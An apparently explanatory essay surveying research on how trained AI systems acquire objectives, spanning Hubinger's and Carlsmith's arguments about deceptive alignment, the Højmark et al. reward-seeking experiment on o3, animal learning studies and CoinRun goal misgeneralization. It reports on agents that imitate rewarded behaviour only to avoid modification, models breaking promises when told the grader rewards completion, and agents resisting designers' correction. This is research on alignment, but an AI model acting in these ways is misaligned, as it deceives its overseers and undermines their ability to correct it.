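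Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, expects such translations to go badly. Byrnes had proposed the 2023 plan to give an AI's concept of human flourishing a very high value, and has since grown more pessimistic about it. A concept like flourishing is a bundle of associations that changes as its owner learns. In familiar situations the associations agree. In a strange one they may conflict, as they do when someone could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. (Byrnes counts this among the costs of no longer updating an AI's desires, a strategy the essay examines at length.)

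A person in that position would keep considering the case from different angles and notice how they felt about it. Byrnes describes this as repeatedly consulting one's innate social instincts, which still respond when the concept no longer clearly applies. An AI without such instincts might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones that start with no value, and become indifferent.

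Byrnes thinks that people overlook this danger because "flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good". When people judge whether an unfamiliar future would count as flourishing, they are largely asking whether it seems good to them, so the concept appears to work well everywhere. An AI that had learned the word's associations would be doing something different when it judged the same future.

Some concepts may not survive in a better world model. One example is manipulation, which Byrnes discusses in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, people trace the action back to Bob's will and call it manipulation. If Bob tells the truth, people trace it back to the will of the person who pressed the button. This way of thinking assumes that nothing causes a person's will. An AI that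 could predict people accurately would see every decision as the effect of earlier circumstances, including its own remarks, so the distinction between advice and manipulation would weaken.

People manage with a mistaken concept of the will, but Byrnes doubts that such a concept would restrain an AI. The moon appears to follow a person walking at night, but that person can still plan a flight to the moon because the calculations don't use the impression. An AI might likewise keep its old concept of manipulation but plan its conversations with a better model that doesn't include that concept.

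John Wentworth replied that there may be a sound concept of manipulation after all. He argued that a mind that solves large problems by assigning parts of them to separate processes would fail if each process took over the others to serve its own part. Any capable mind must therefore have some way to prevent this, and perhaps the same one tends to emerge everywhere. Byrnes answered that human minds are not made of separate solvers, and that people keep the larger goal in mind while working on a detail. Wentworth objected that they often forget it. He admitted that his argument gives a reason to think the concept exists but does not define it.

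Beren Millidge challenged the claim that an AI would have nothing to consult. Models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, drawing on intuitions acquired from human writing and from training on a written statement of values. He also gives instinct less credit for human morality. For most of history, almost nobody objected to slavery, though many saw the suffering every day. Concern for distant strangers spread through argument and culture, and some people now feel it as strongly as any instinct. Millidge would rather be ruled by a being with Claude Opus's morality than by a person chosen at random.

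Byrnes agrees that present models are basically fine, and concedes that the argument about the illusion might need more thought. But he attributes their good behaviour mainly to imitation of people, and expects imitation to matter less as reinforcement learning plays a larger part in training. He also doubts that their performance on strange cases proves much, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. The care agent's problem is easy in this respect, because doctors and patients have written a great deal about the difference between feeling better and being cured. A model that learned from them could make a good guess at what its designers meant by "health". Millidge doesn't claim that the method would work for a distinction that nobody has yet drawn. He is unsure how well people manage this either, and notes that an ancient Egyptian would probably disapprove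 of modern morality.

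## Which design training tends to produce

In most modern systems, developers don't write the agent's objective, so they can't choose where it gets its input. They write a *training objective*, a rule for scoring behaviour, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that would have raised the score. If the finished network pursues anything, its objective formed during training. That objective might be hard-wired, a pointer into the network's world model, or something else, and the developers have to find out afterwards.

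The training objective is only an attempt to express the target. If it rewards a network based on nurses' reports about patients, the network could learn that objective perfectly and still neglect the patients' health. Most of the theory concerns how the network's objective relates to the training objective, not whether the training objective matches the target.

### Copying an objective and knowing about it

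Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways for information about the training objective to enter a network, a distinction they credit to Paul Christiano. A network *internalises* the objective if gradient descent builds it into whatever the network uses to rank outcomes. It *models* the objective if the information becomes part of its world model, perhaps through text about how its developers train it. Modelling the objective doesn't by itself make the network pursue it, just as an employee can know exactly what earns a bonus without caring whether the company does well.

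Suppose training rewards an agent for collecting gold coins until it does so reliably. The agent's objective might contain a full description of gold coins, which makes the agent *internally aligned*. The objective might instead point to the variable in the agent's world model that represents what training rewards, which makes the agent *corrigibly aligned*. Or the agent might want something else, such as stamps, and collect coins only because it expects training to change it if it doesn't. Hubinger and colleagues call that agent *deceptively aligned*.

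In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) illustrates the three designs with people who follow the Bible. Jesus has the same values as God. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says and studies it to find out. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics but is afraid of hell. They all behave alike in ordinary circumstances, but they would respond differently to new information. For example, suppose the agent learns partway through training that gilded coins don't count.

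| Objective | Response to the news |
|---|---|
| Copy | Goes on collecting gilded coins until gradient descent corrects the description |
| Pointer to what training rewards | Stops collecting them |
| Imitation in the service of another goal | Stops collecting them for as long as training could still change it |

An agent has reason to imitate the behavior that training rewards only if it cares about what happens after its parameters change, knows what training selects for, and expects training to stop changing it eventually. Hubinger and colleagues give an example with five runs through a small grid. Training rewards reaching corner A, the agent's goal is to reach corner B, and gradient descent can change the agent only after the first two runs. If the agent goes to B immediately, training gives it the goal of reaching A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs,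 it keeps its goal and can reach B in the remaining three.

### Which objective is shortest to describe

Hubinger's talk treats a network as having three parts, whose descriptions add up:

L(network) = L(world model) + L(search procedure) + L(objective)

Any capable agent needs much the same world model and ability to search for plans, so the designs differ only in how much they must encode to specify the goal. A copy has to encode the whole training objective. A pointer only has to encode where the world model already represents that objective. An imitator needs only some long-term goal, which can be arbitrarily simple.

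A pointer needs less specification than a direct encoding only if the agent can learn the objective from what it observes. Early humans, for instance, had no way to learn that genes exist.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, offers rough numbers for a network with a trillion parameters. Suppose it devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complicated as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes up about a million parameters at most:

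10¹² × 0.01 / 10⁴ = 10⁶

A second copy of "honesty" inside the objective would therefore use no more than about a millionth of the network. A pointer would use far less. Even if the world model held 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about a thousand trillion, a 50-bit address could pick out any one of them, which comes to 50 parameters at one parameter per bit. A complicated concept also doesn't need a longer address than a simple one. Once a network has learned both, pointing to wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent things, may take no more parameters than pointing to pleasure.

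On these figures, a pointer could use up to a million fewer parameters than a copy, while an imitator could use at most 50 fewer than a pointer. A preference for short descriptions would therefore count against the copy but barely distinguish the pointer from the imitator.

Whether gradient descent favours simpler goals is an empirical question. It might do so because a goal that takes fewer parameters to encode leaves more for other uses, which raises the score, but freeing a millionth of the network would hardly raise it at all. It might also have a built-in bias towards simplicity. Carlsmith mentions experiments by Chris Mingard and others in which networks with random parameters were more likely to compute simple functions than complicated ones. He had not examined them closely, and he doubts that the usual explanation for such a bias applies to goals. A bias towards simple patterns helps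 a network predict the world because many real patterns are simple, but there is no true goal for a simple goal to match. An extreme bias would also imply that an agent trained entirely on gold coins might want to maximise hydrogen, if hydrogen were the simplest thing to want.

Another objection, from a reader of Hubinger's talk, is that an imitator needs a pointer too. To do well in training, it has to use its world model to work out what training rewards, so some part of it must refer to that variable. A corrigibly aligned agent could use the same reference as its objective, and the imitator's advantage would disappear.

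Hubinger argues that the imitator works out what training rewards while it is running, so the answer exists only in the network's temporary activity and adds nothing to the length of the stored description. This gives the imitator an advantage only if the pointer agent can't save space in the same way. If the world model were extremely compact, perhaps little more than the laws of physics, the network would have to derive every other concept as it ran, and a pointer would have no stored concept to refer to. But a network trained on human writing already stores concepts such as honesty and approval, and either agent can look them up.

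### Which objective is quickest to use

Speed favours the copy, because an internally aligned agent can apply its objective directly, whereas a pointer agent first has to work out what its pointer refers to. An imitator has to do this too, and also has to keep checking whether it is safe to stop pretending. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a limit on computation would favour copies, but they don't know by how much, since the extra reasoning may be trivial compared with the computation a difficult task needs. In the later talk, Hubinger rates the pointer as nearly as fast as the copy. A penalty on computation would also favour crude proxies, which save work, as pain does for animals.

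How much training favours speed is another empirical question. Hubinger expects speed to matter less as developers look for networks that cope well with new data. He cites a comparison of translation networks of different sizes, in which those just large enough to fit their training examples did worst on new text. He takes this to mean that the solutions that use the fewest resources generalise badly. However, network size is a doubtful measure of speed, and Carlsmith uses the number of parameters to measure simplicity. One of Hubinger's readers also argued that computing power is always limited, so a network that uses less of it on one thing can do more of another.

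A copy also has the drawback of any fixed objective. By definition, the agent's own discoveries don't update it, so gradient descent must make every correction.

For the same reason, a pointer agent would not choose to turn its pointer into a copy. If Luther fixed his values to his present understanding of the Bible, he would keep them even after discovering that he had misread a passage or that his Bible was a forgery. Hubinger adds that the agent may not control whether this happens, since gradient descent makes the changes.

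### When knowledge outruns the proxies

Length and speed determine the outcome only if training produces much the same network whatever route it takes. The evidence on this is mixed. Hubinger cites experiments in which researchers further trained several copies of the language model BERT on the same data, and some then performed very differently on new tests. He also cites networks that did badly at arithmetic for a long time and then settled on the exact solution. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning tended to amplify whichever motive dominated at the start.

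Hubinger's main argument for pointers concerns the order in which a network learns things. It starts with an agent that has learned some crude proxies, such as a faulty gold-coin detector. Gradient descent can raise the agent's score by improving the detector or by improving the agent's knowledge of the world. Both have diminishing returns, so training is unlikely to perfect one before the other is well advanced. Hubinger expects most of the gains to come from knowledge of the world, because good plans are harder to find than rough proxies.

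At some point, then, the world model has to represent gold coins better than the detector does, because the agent needs to know where coins come from and how they behave in order to plan. Suppose the detector misjudges 12 of every 100 round yellow objects and the world model misjudges only two. Fixing one kind of detector mistake might remove one or two of those errors, while connecting the agent's choices to the world model's concept of a gold coin would remove ten.

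The change need not be sudden. Suppose the agent scores each object by

(1 − α) · d + α · c

where d is the detector's output and c is the world model's estimate that the object is a gold coin. At first α is 0. A small increase tips some close decisions the right way, so gradient descent has a reason to continue, and the detector gradually loses its influence. When α reaches 1, the value feature has given way to a pointer.

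The agent would become internally aligned instead only if it developed a perfect detector before it understood how its developers were training it. Hubinger thinks this is very unlikely if the training objective is complicated, but possible if the objective is simple, such as predicting text.

The claim that a network's knowledge grows faster than its proxies improve is empirical, and Hubinger's evidence for it is indirect. He pointed out that developers were using far more computing power for pretraining, in which a network learns to predict text, than for fine-tuning its behaviour. An audience member objected that this might only mean that the reward takes little computing power to learn, in which case training could perfect the proxies early. Hubinger replied that this is true only for a network that already understands the world, and agreed that it would be informative to train an agent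 from scratch on the reward alone with the same computing power. The comparison is also out of date. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) notes that the leading developers have been greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which shapes what a network does as well as what it knows.

### Slightly wrong pointers

Hubinger considers a pointer more likely than a copy, but he still expects the right pointer to be hard to produce through training. The world model has many variables similar to the one for what the trainers want. The agent could acquire a pointer to whatever this person says, whatever the person in that chair says, whatever the head of the company says or whatever this computer stores. In nearly every training episode, all of these pointers would lead to the same action.

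A wrong pointer lowers the score only in episodes where it picks out something different from the right one. If the person in the chair is the intended trainer 999 times in 1,000, the agent will go through about 1,000 episodes, on average, before the mistake lowers its score. Gradient descent may then shift the pointer to another near neighbour, and that error will also go uncorrected until an episode exposes it. The agent's knowledge doesn't speed this up, because even if it learns that its trainers meant someone else, its goal still points to the person in the chair.

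Hubinger argues that imitation avoids this long series of corrections. Gradient descent would only have to change the agent's desire for gold coins in this episode into a desire for gold coins for all time. The agent would then work out on its own that it should satisfy its trainers for now, and would use everything it knew about their wishes to do so. Hubinger therefore thinks imitation is the most likely of the three outcomes.

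Carlsmith does not see why gradient descent should be able to jump straight to imitation but not to the correct pointer. If early training leaves an agent with a slightly skewed idea of honesty, correcting the idea seems no bigger a change than making the agent want skewed honesty forever and scheme to bring it about. He worries more about the number of long-term goals that would lead to imitation, because with so many of them, one may be closer to the agent's current goal than the correct pointer is. Similarly, if a neighborhood has ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones, the nearest is probably Chinese, even if any given Mexican restaurant is as likely to be close as any given Chinese one.

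Gradient descent also has to work in small steps, each of which raises the score. The switch from detector to concept allows this, because even a weak connection to a better concept improves some choices. But a slightly longer time horizon may not improve any, because an agent that cares about the next six minutes instead of the next five still has no reason to please its trainers for the sake of what it could do after training. Carlsmith considers this a fairly strong objection to the idea that training would convert an agent to imitation, but he does not rule out that a network with so many parameters might offer a gradual route.

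### Goals that begin as pointers

The argument from outrun proxies assumes that the objective and the world model start out separate. Another objection to Hubinger's talk was that they probably share internal representations. If so, a better concept of gold coins would improve the objective as soon as it formed, and the world model would not accumulate knowledge that the objective doesn't use.

The way networks process information gives some support to the idea that training produces pointers. In an image network, early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones to whole objects. The layers that determine the action come last, so they can use concepts computed by earlier layers. An objective that forms in these last layers may read latent variables from the beginning.

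Pretraining strengthens the case, because a language model learns about instructions, honesty and harm from human writing before its developers do much to shape its goals. In Hubinger's account, proxies come first and understanding comes later. If the model had no goals of its own after pretraining, it would have no crude detector to replace, and fine-tuning would only need to connect its behaviour to a concept it already had. The model would also lack the long-term goal that an imitator needs.

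Neither consideration guarantees a good pointer. Many networks have connections that carry early features directly to later layers, so an objective that forms late can still depend on simple features. An objective that depends on a latent variable may also use the wrong one, such as "the user seems satisfied".

Choosing between such variables is harder when developers can reward only behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that reinforcement learning strengthens a motive to the extent that acting on it earns reward. The essay considers a coding agent whose reward combines the number of tests its program passes with a rating from another network. The agent could earn the maximum reward if it wanted reward itself, if it wanted something in the distant future that it could get only by being deployed, or if it had a bundle of narrow motives, each suited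 to one kind of task.

The motive the developers intended may earn less reward than any of these. If some tests contain errors, an agent that wants to write correct code will fail them, while one that wants to pass tests will not. In that case, more training makes the intended pointer less likely.

How varied the training is also matters. If the developers use only a few reward rules, a few narrow motives may be enough. These motives resemble a hard-wired objective because they depend on particular triggers. An agent that keeps meeting unfamiliar tasks will often have no suitable narrow motive, but a general desire for reward will help whenever it can work out what would earn reward. Variety therefore favours objectives that depend on the agent's beliefs, though these may be beliefs about what earns reward rather than about what the developers want.

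According to the essay, training probably won't always find the highest-scoring motive. Much of existing language models' behaviour still comes from pretraining, and developers can make the intended motive prominent from the start by describing it to the model. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the account leaves out what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own motives.

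### Changing what a network believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues directly tested whether a network's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns reward. They fine-tuned two copies of the same network on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the automatic grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

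The networks were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning for capability, which included no safety training.

| Version | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning on either set of documents had the side effect of making honesty more prominent in general, since each set reduced promise-breaking in the early version. They also tested preferences about coding style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. On average across 14 evaluations, the grader's supposed preferences gained influence as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents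 set users against developers and left the grader out, so a general increase in obedience to the documents is an unlikely explanation.

The experiment closely resembles the test for a pointer objective. The estimate that the experimenter changes is the agent's belief about the grader. An agent that had internalised "finish the task" would have no reason to respond to news about the grader. The late version did respond, so its objective appears to have depended on its beliefs. The result does not distinguish a pointer from imitation, because an agent would break the promise whether it wanted the grader's approval for its own sake or in order to escape modification.

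In either case, the variable was not the one the developers wanted. In 2022 Hubinger thought an agent was fairly unlikely to come to care about the reward signal itself, because reward is complicated to define in terms of the agent's surroundings and trainers could devise episodes that separate it from what they want. Højmark and colleagues explain why such episodes may not help. An agent with a pointer to the person in the chair eventually loses some reward, so gradient descent can correct the pointer. But an agent that correctly predicts what the grader will reward loses none in any episode, so training on reward has no mistake to correct.

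## How animal brains combine the two designs

Animals are born with fixed detectors but grow up to care about things that no detector registers. A newborn baby turns towards face-like patterns. As an adult, the same person may worry about a friend abroad who has stopped writing. No sense organ signals that the friend is in trouble, so the worry must depend on the person's model of the world.

A mixed design could produce this change, much as rewards for smiles taught the household robot to value a phone call. An innate detector, d(o), responds to a crude sign of something important, such as a face. Meanwhile the brain learns a world model with latent variables, such as z for "my mother is near". A learned evaluator takes z as its input, and the detector's signal trains it:

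V(z) = v · z

v ← v + η [ d(o) − V(z) ] · z

Here v is the value that the evaluator attaches to z, starting at 0, and η is again the speed of learning. Suppose η is 0.1, and both d(o) and z are 1 whenever the mother leans over the cot. After 20 visits, v has risen to about 0.88. Then the baby hears her footsteps in the dark. The detector, which is a value feature, returns 0 because there is no face to see. But the world model puts z at 0.9, so the evaluator, which is a pointer objective trained by the detector, returns 0.79.

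### Two systems in the chick

Newly hatched chicks follow a conspicuous moving object and soon prefer it to others, a process biologists call filial imprinting. In the 1980s, Mark Johnson, Gabriel Horn and their colleagues kept chicks in the dark after hatching, then showed them either a rotating red box or a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic hen. The chicks tended to prefer whichever object they had seen. But over the next day their preferences shifted towards the fowl, even in chicks that had seen the box. Chicks that had seen neither object developed the same bias if they had been able to run about.

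The bias is crude and depends on the arrangement of the head and neck. Chicks preferred an intact fowl to one with its parts jumbled up, but they liked a stuffed duck or polecat just as much as the intact fowl. The learned preference is much more specific, since a chick can learn to tell the hen it grew up with from another hen. Damage to one small region of the forebrain removed that ability and the learned preference for the box, but left the bias towards hen-like objects, so the two must depend at least partly on different parts of the brain.

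Johnson and Horn proposed that the bias turns the chick towards a hen, and the learning system then picks up what that particular hen looks like. The detector can influence learning by controlling what the chick looks at, without sending a reward. In a farmyard, the nearest thing with a head and neck is usually the mother. These experiments are good evidence that a fixed detector works alongside a learned preference, but weaker evidence for a pointer objective, because a chick could recognise its mother by sight without inferring anything hidden.

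### A cue for salt

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports another test of whether a learned value is stored or worked out afresh. Twelve rats learned that when a metal lever slid out of the wall, they would get a squirt of salt water in the mouth, three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third lever by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall, and nibbled the sugar lever.

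The researchers then injected two drugs that imitate the brain signals of severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and gnawed it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day, but their behaviour towards the other levers hardly changed. Once their salt levels recovered, the attraction largely disappeared, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

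A stored value can't explain this. Every experience of the lever had been bad, so an agent that remembered only how good or bad things had been would have avoided it until it tasted the salt again. The rats must have remembered that the lever meant salt, and combined that memory with their current need:

V(lever) = P(salt | lever) · u(salt, need)

With P at 1, the lever's value might go from −4 to +4 as soon as the need changed. The rats had learned P, but their knowledge that salt is good in the new state was presumably innate, because they had never been in that state before.

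Robinson and Berridge use a different formula, which adds the logarithm of a factor κ to the cue's learned value. In the familiar state κ is 1, so it adds nothing, while in the new state it is large enough to make a negative value positive. The larger κ can't apply to every cue, because the sugar lever became no more attractive, so the brain still has to know which lever signals salt.

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats used a model of what the lever predicted. They also cite experiments in which a cue for a food was followed by illness, and the animals developed an aversion to that food even though it had been absent. The cue had apparently evoked a representation of the food itself, along with any value attached to it.

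The salt result has a simpler explanation, though. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, suggest that the brain stores a separate forecast for each kind of reward and weights the forecasts by current need:

V(x) = Σ mᵢ · Vᵢ(x), summed over kinds of reward

The forecast Vᵢ(x) is the amount of reward i that usually follows situation x, and the weight mᵢ is how much the animal needs that reward. The salt lever always has a high forecast for salt, but its value changes sign when the weight on salt does. This requires no planning or cortex, which is consistent with fruit flies also adjusting their behaviour to their needs. There is little direct evidence. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey and found that some responded more to cues for food and others to cues for juice.

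An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by changing what the lever leads to instead of how much the rat needs salt. A rat that plans with a model would lose interest in the lever after seeing someone empty the salt tank, while one that relies on stored forecasts would first need more experience with the lever.

Neither explanation requires a pointer objective. A fixed detector on the tongue registers saltiness. The rats may have had a hard-wired objective for that taste, weighted according to the state of the body, and applied it to the taste they expected. The experiment is strong evidence that animals evaluate what they expect, but it doesn't establish that they value anything beyond what their senses can detect.

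Other work supports the behavioural result but complicates the biological explanation. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, rats drank salt water in one compartment and plain water in another. Later, with no liquid in either compartment, salt-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and other rats preferred the water compartment. These preferences reversed when the researchers swapped the two groups' diets. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) found that a food cue triggered less dopamine release as soon as rats were full, before the cue had been paired again with the unwanted food. Robinson and Berridge saw the largest rise in activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine. But in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, blocking dopamine receptors there did not affect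 rats' appetite for salt.

### When behaviour ignores the outcome

Much animal behaviour doesn't respond so quickly to a change in value. Researchers use outcome devaluation to find out which behaviour does. They teach an animal to work for a food, make the food less attractive, and see whether the animal still works for it when no food arrives.

In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) taught 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. On the final training schedule, presses produced a drink at unpredictable intervals averaging 30 seconds. Some mice trained on this schedule for two days and the rest for seven. Before one test, each mouse could drink as much as it liked of the flavour it had worked for. Before another, it got the other flavour, to control for general fullness. Mice with two days of training pressed much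 less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, while mice with seven days pressed about equally in both tests.

The mice with longer training also did not adjust when pressing the lever began to delay their drinks. The researchers delivered a drink every 20 seconds but restarted the clock whenever a mouse pressed the lever. Mice with little training soon pressed less, but those with longer training kept pressing and so got fewer drinks.

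Behaviour like theirs is a habit, which a familiar situation triggers without any evaluation of the outcome. A habit has no objective at the moment of acting, whether hard-wired or a pointer. But the animal still has the knowledge it needs to behave flexibly. When Manusky and colleagues temporarily silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, mice with seven days of training again took account of what they had just drunk.

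Long training doesn't always produce habits. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* found that rats working for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions, though individuals varied. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, where the lever's appearance marked the start of each trial, rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but quickly became insensitive.

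An experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine seems to contradict the salt study. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) compares the two. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When they were tested thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. So these rats had to learn from experience that sugar water is especially good for thirst, while the salt-deprived rats did not need any such experience with salt.

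Byrnes suspects that timing explains the difference. In the salt study, the lever withdrew after eight seconds and the squirt came immediately. In the other study, the rat had to press, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. Byrnes suggests that innate circuits deep in the brain respond to learned forecasts of bodily events, such as "salt is about to arrive", and that these forecasts fade within seconds or after a few intermediate steps. For example, a person's heart may race when someone they love is about to walk in, but not while they are proofreading a job application that might eventually impress that person.

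Dickinson and Balleine's own results provide some support. Rats trained while hungry and tested while full kept pressing the lever but rarely opened the flap, the last step before the food. A later experiment confirmed that experience mattered less for almost immediate outcomes than for more distant ones. The circuits that Byrnes proposes are still conjecture. The contrast between the studies is also imperfect, because Robinson and Berridge cite older work in which salt-deprived rats did press more on a lever associated with salt.

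### Concepts that genes can't locate

A taste has a fixed entry point into the nervous system, but a concept such as death does not. Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, compares the genome to a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. Like Hibbard's designer, the programmer has to write the objective before the AI has learned its world model, so can't know where the model will store "tree" or in what form. If the cortex starts out more or less random, as Turner thinks likely, genes face the same problem. They can wire a detector for cute faces to the nerve cells of the eye, which are in predictable places, but they can't wire one that fires whenever someone thinks about death, status or cheating on a partner.

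Genes might be able to specify where a learned concept is if concepts develop in roughly the same place in everyone. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently. If concern for others depended on a circuit connected to the usual location of the concept of a person, people born blind should lack whatever concern that circuit produces. Turner put the chance that genes directly access several interesting mental events at about 8%, and later lowered it to 3%.

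One reader objected that the genome can reach learned concepts indirectly. Older parts of the brain respond to danger with fear and changes in the body, and the cortex learns to predict those responses. The thought of a menacing stranger with a weapon then sets off the older circuits, even though no gene specifies where the brain stores that concept. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts. The process is much the same as the mixed design, and it is compatible with Turner's narrower claim because the connection between the concept and the older circuits still has to be learned.

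Critics have also pointed to inheritance. Byrnes notes that identical twins have remarkably similar personalities, and that those raised in different families in the same country are about as similar as those raised together. But genes could produce such similarities by strengthening a detector or speeding up learning, without specifying any concept. Someone replying to the behaviour-genetics critique *The heritability of human values* guessed that describing innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

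### Compassion for people who are absent

A detector that keeps training the evaluator can also erase what the evaluator learned from it. Suppose someone's learned evaluator gives a reaction of 0.8 to the thought of a friend in pain, but the friend is far away, so the innate detectors detect no one and return 0. With η at 0.1, each such thought would reduce the reaction by a tenth. After 20 thoughts it would be about 0.1, and people would lose their concern for anyone they couldn't see.

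In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes suggests that the brain avoids this by switching the learning off. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and certain kinds of touch, and train a model that recognises the presence of other people. The model learns only while the senses detect somebody. Adding this condition to the formula gives

v ← v + g · η [ d(o) − V(z) ] · z

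where g is 1 when someone is present and 0 otherwise. The learned model keeps working when g is 0. It can therefore respond to the mere idea of a person, and an absent friend's pain stays at 0.8.

Byrnes illustrates this with a supernatural being who offers a worse bargain each day. On the tenth day, the being offers a small bubble tea for pressing a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens, and nobody would ever find out. Most people would refuse because the thought of the aliens suffering is unpleasant in itself. They would refuse even if the aliens had no faces and spoke in gurgles, so that no innate detector would respond to them. Byrnes contrasts this with an AI whose rewards depend only on outward behaviour. Each time it breaks a rule unnoticed and achieves its goal, training strengthens its motivation to do so again.

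A commenter expected at least 1–5% of people to keep pressing the button, and argued that the police and our dependence on one another explain more good behaviour than instinct does. Byrnes largely agreed, and said he meant the example to prove that such kindness is possible, not that it is common.

Researchers have good evidence that chicks and human babies are born with a bias towards face-like patterns, but the switch on learning is Byrnes's hypothesis, and the essay describes its own version as oversimplified. If the hypothesis is right, the same mechanism could also preserve mistakes. When the thought of a spider is enough to cause alarm, the brain may treat that alarm as confirmation that spiders are dangerous. Seeing thousands of harmless spiders might then not reduce the fear, and the person may need carefully planned exposure therapy.

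### When to stop retraining

Byrnes sees a general trade-off for AI that learns as brains may do. If the innate signal keeps retraining an agent's desires, they increasingly fit the signal, including its flaws. An AI rewarded for signs of human happiness might learn to produce those signs by forcing or altering people. If retraining stops, the agent's desires depend on the concepts it had at that point, and may extrapolate badly when those concepts change. A chick that has imprinted on a red box and is slow to change its attachment has this second problem, although the box itself does not change.

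The obvious compromise, stopping all retraining at the right moment, may not work because there may be no such moment. Byrnes doubts that agents learn the intended desire first and the flawed one later. For example, an agent may learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people get annoyed as soon as they catch it misleading them. One of Byrnes's readers similarly argued that an agent can have both problems at once, so a compromise isn't enough.

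Byrnes finds selective pauses more promising, though he has no complete solution. Designers could let desires keep changing but limit the strength of new ones, so that none could rival the main goal. An agent might also choose which new desires to avoid, like a person who never tries cigarettes for fear of coming to want them. But an agent with bad desires could use the same foresight to keep its designers from correcting them.

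An agent's desires are also harder to predict if they stop changing, because they then depend on the order in which the agent happened to learn things. With unlimited retraining, designers can at least study the reward signal and ask what would maximise it.

### Handing over to the learned concept

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, has proposed using the crude detector only to find the right concept. The world model learns independently while the detector runs alongside it. The system then finds the latent variable that best matches the detector's output, ties the objective to that variable, and stops using the detector. From then on, whatever the agent learns about people also improves its objective. Cannell argues that such an objective has to change with the world model anyway to survive changes in the agent's concepts. He accepts that none of this happens automatically,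 and regards finding the right concept as the central problem.

The variable that best matches a signal can be the wrong one, as it was when the care agent's designers matched variables to the carer's reports. Suppose a person is present in 50 of 100 scenes. A face detector fires in 40 of those, and in five of the others because of dolls or photographs. The variable "a person is here" agrees with the detector in 85 scenes, but "a face-like pattern is in view" agrees in all 100. A search for the best match would select the pattern, and the objective would then be wrong wherever the detector is wrong.

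Several detectors with different weaknesses would help. If voice and touch detectors were added, each with the same error rates as the face detector but independent errors, "a person is here" would still agree with each detector in 85 scenes, on average. The face-like pattern would agree with the face detector in 100 scenes but with each of the other two in only 75, for an average of about 83, so "a person is here" would now have the higher average. With only two detectors, the pattern's average would still be higher, at 87.5 to 85.

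The margin is small, and "at least two of these signs are present" would beat both, also with an average of 87.5. A world model is less likely to form that variable than the concept of a person, which explains far more of what happens next. The outcome of the handover therefore depends on its timing. If the search runs before the model has a concept of a person, it can only select among signs.

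## Evidence from reinforcement learning agents

Game-playing networks are easier to study than animals because researchers choose every reward and can alter the network's internal activity directly. The best-known test uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and finishes by touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The layouts differed, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Agents received a reward of 10 for touching the coin and no other rewards.

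The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

An agent that ignores coins will still touch many of them by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

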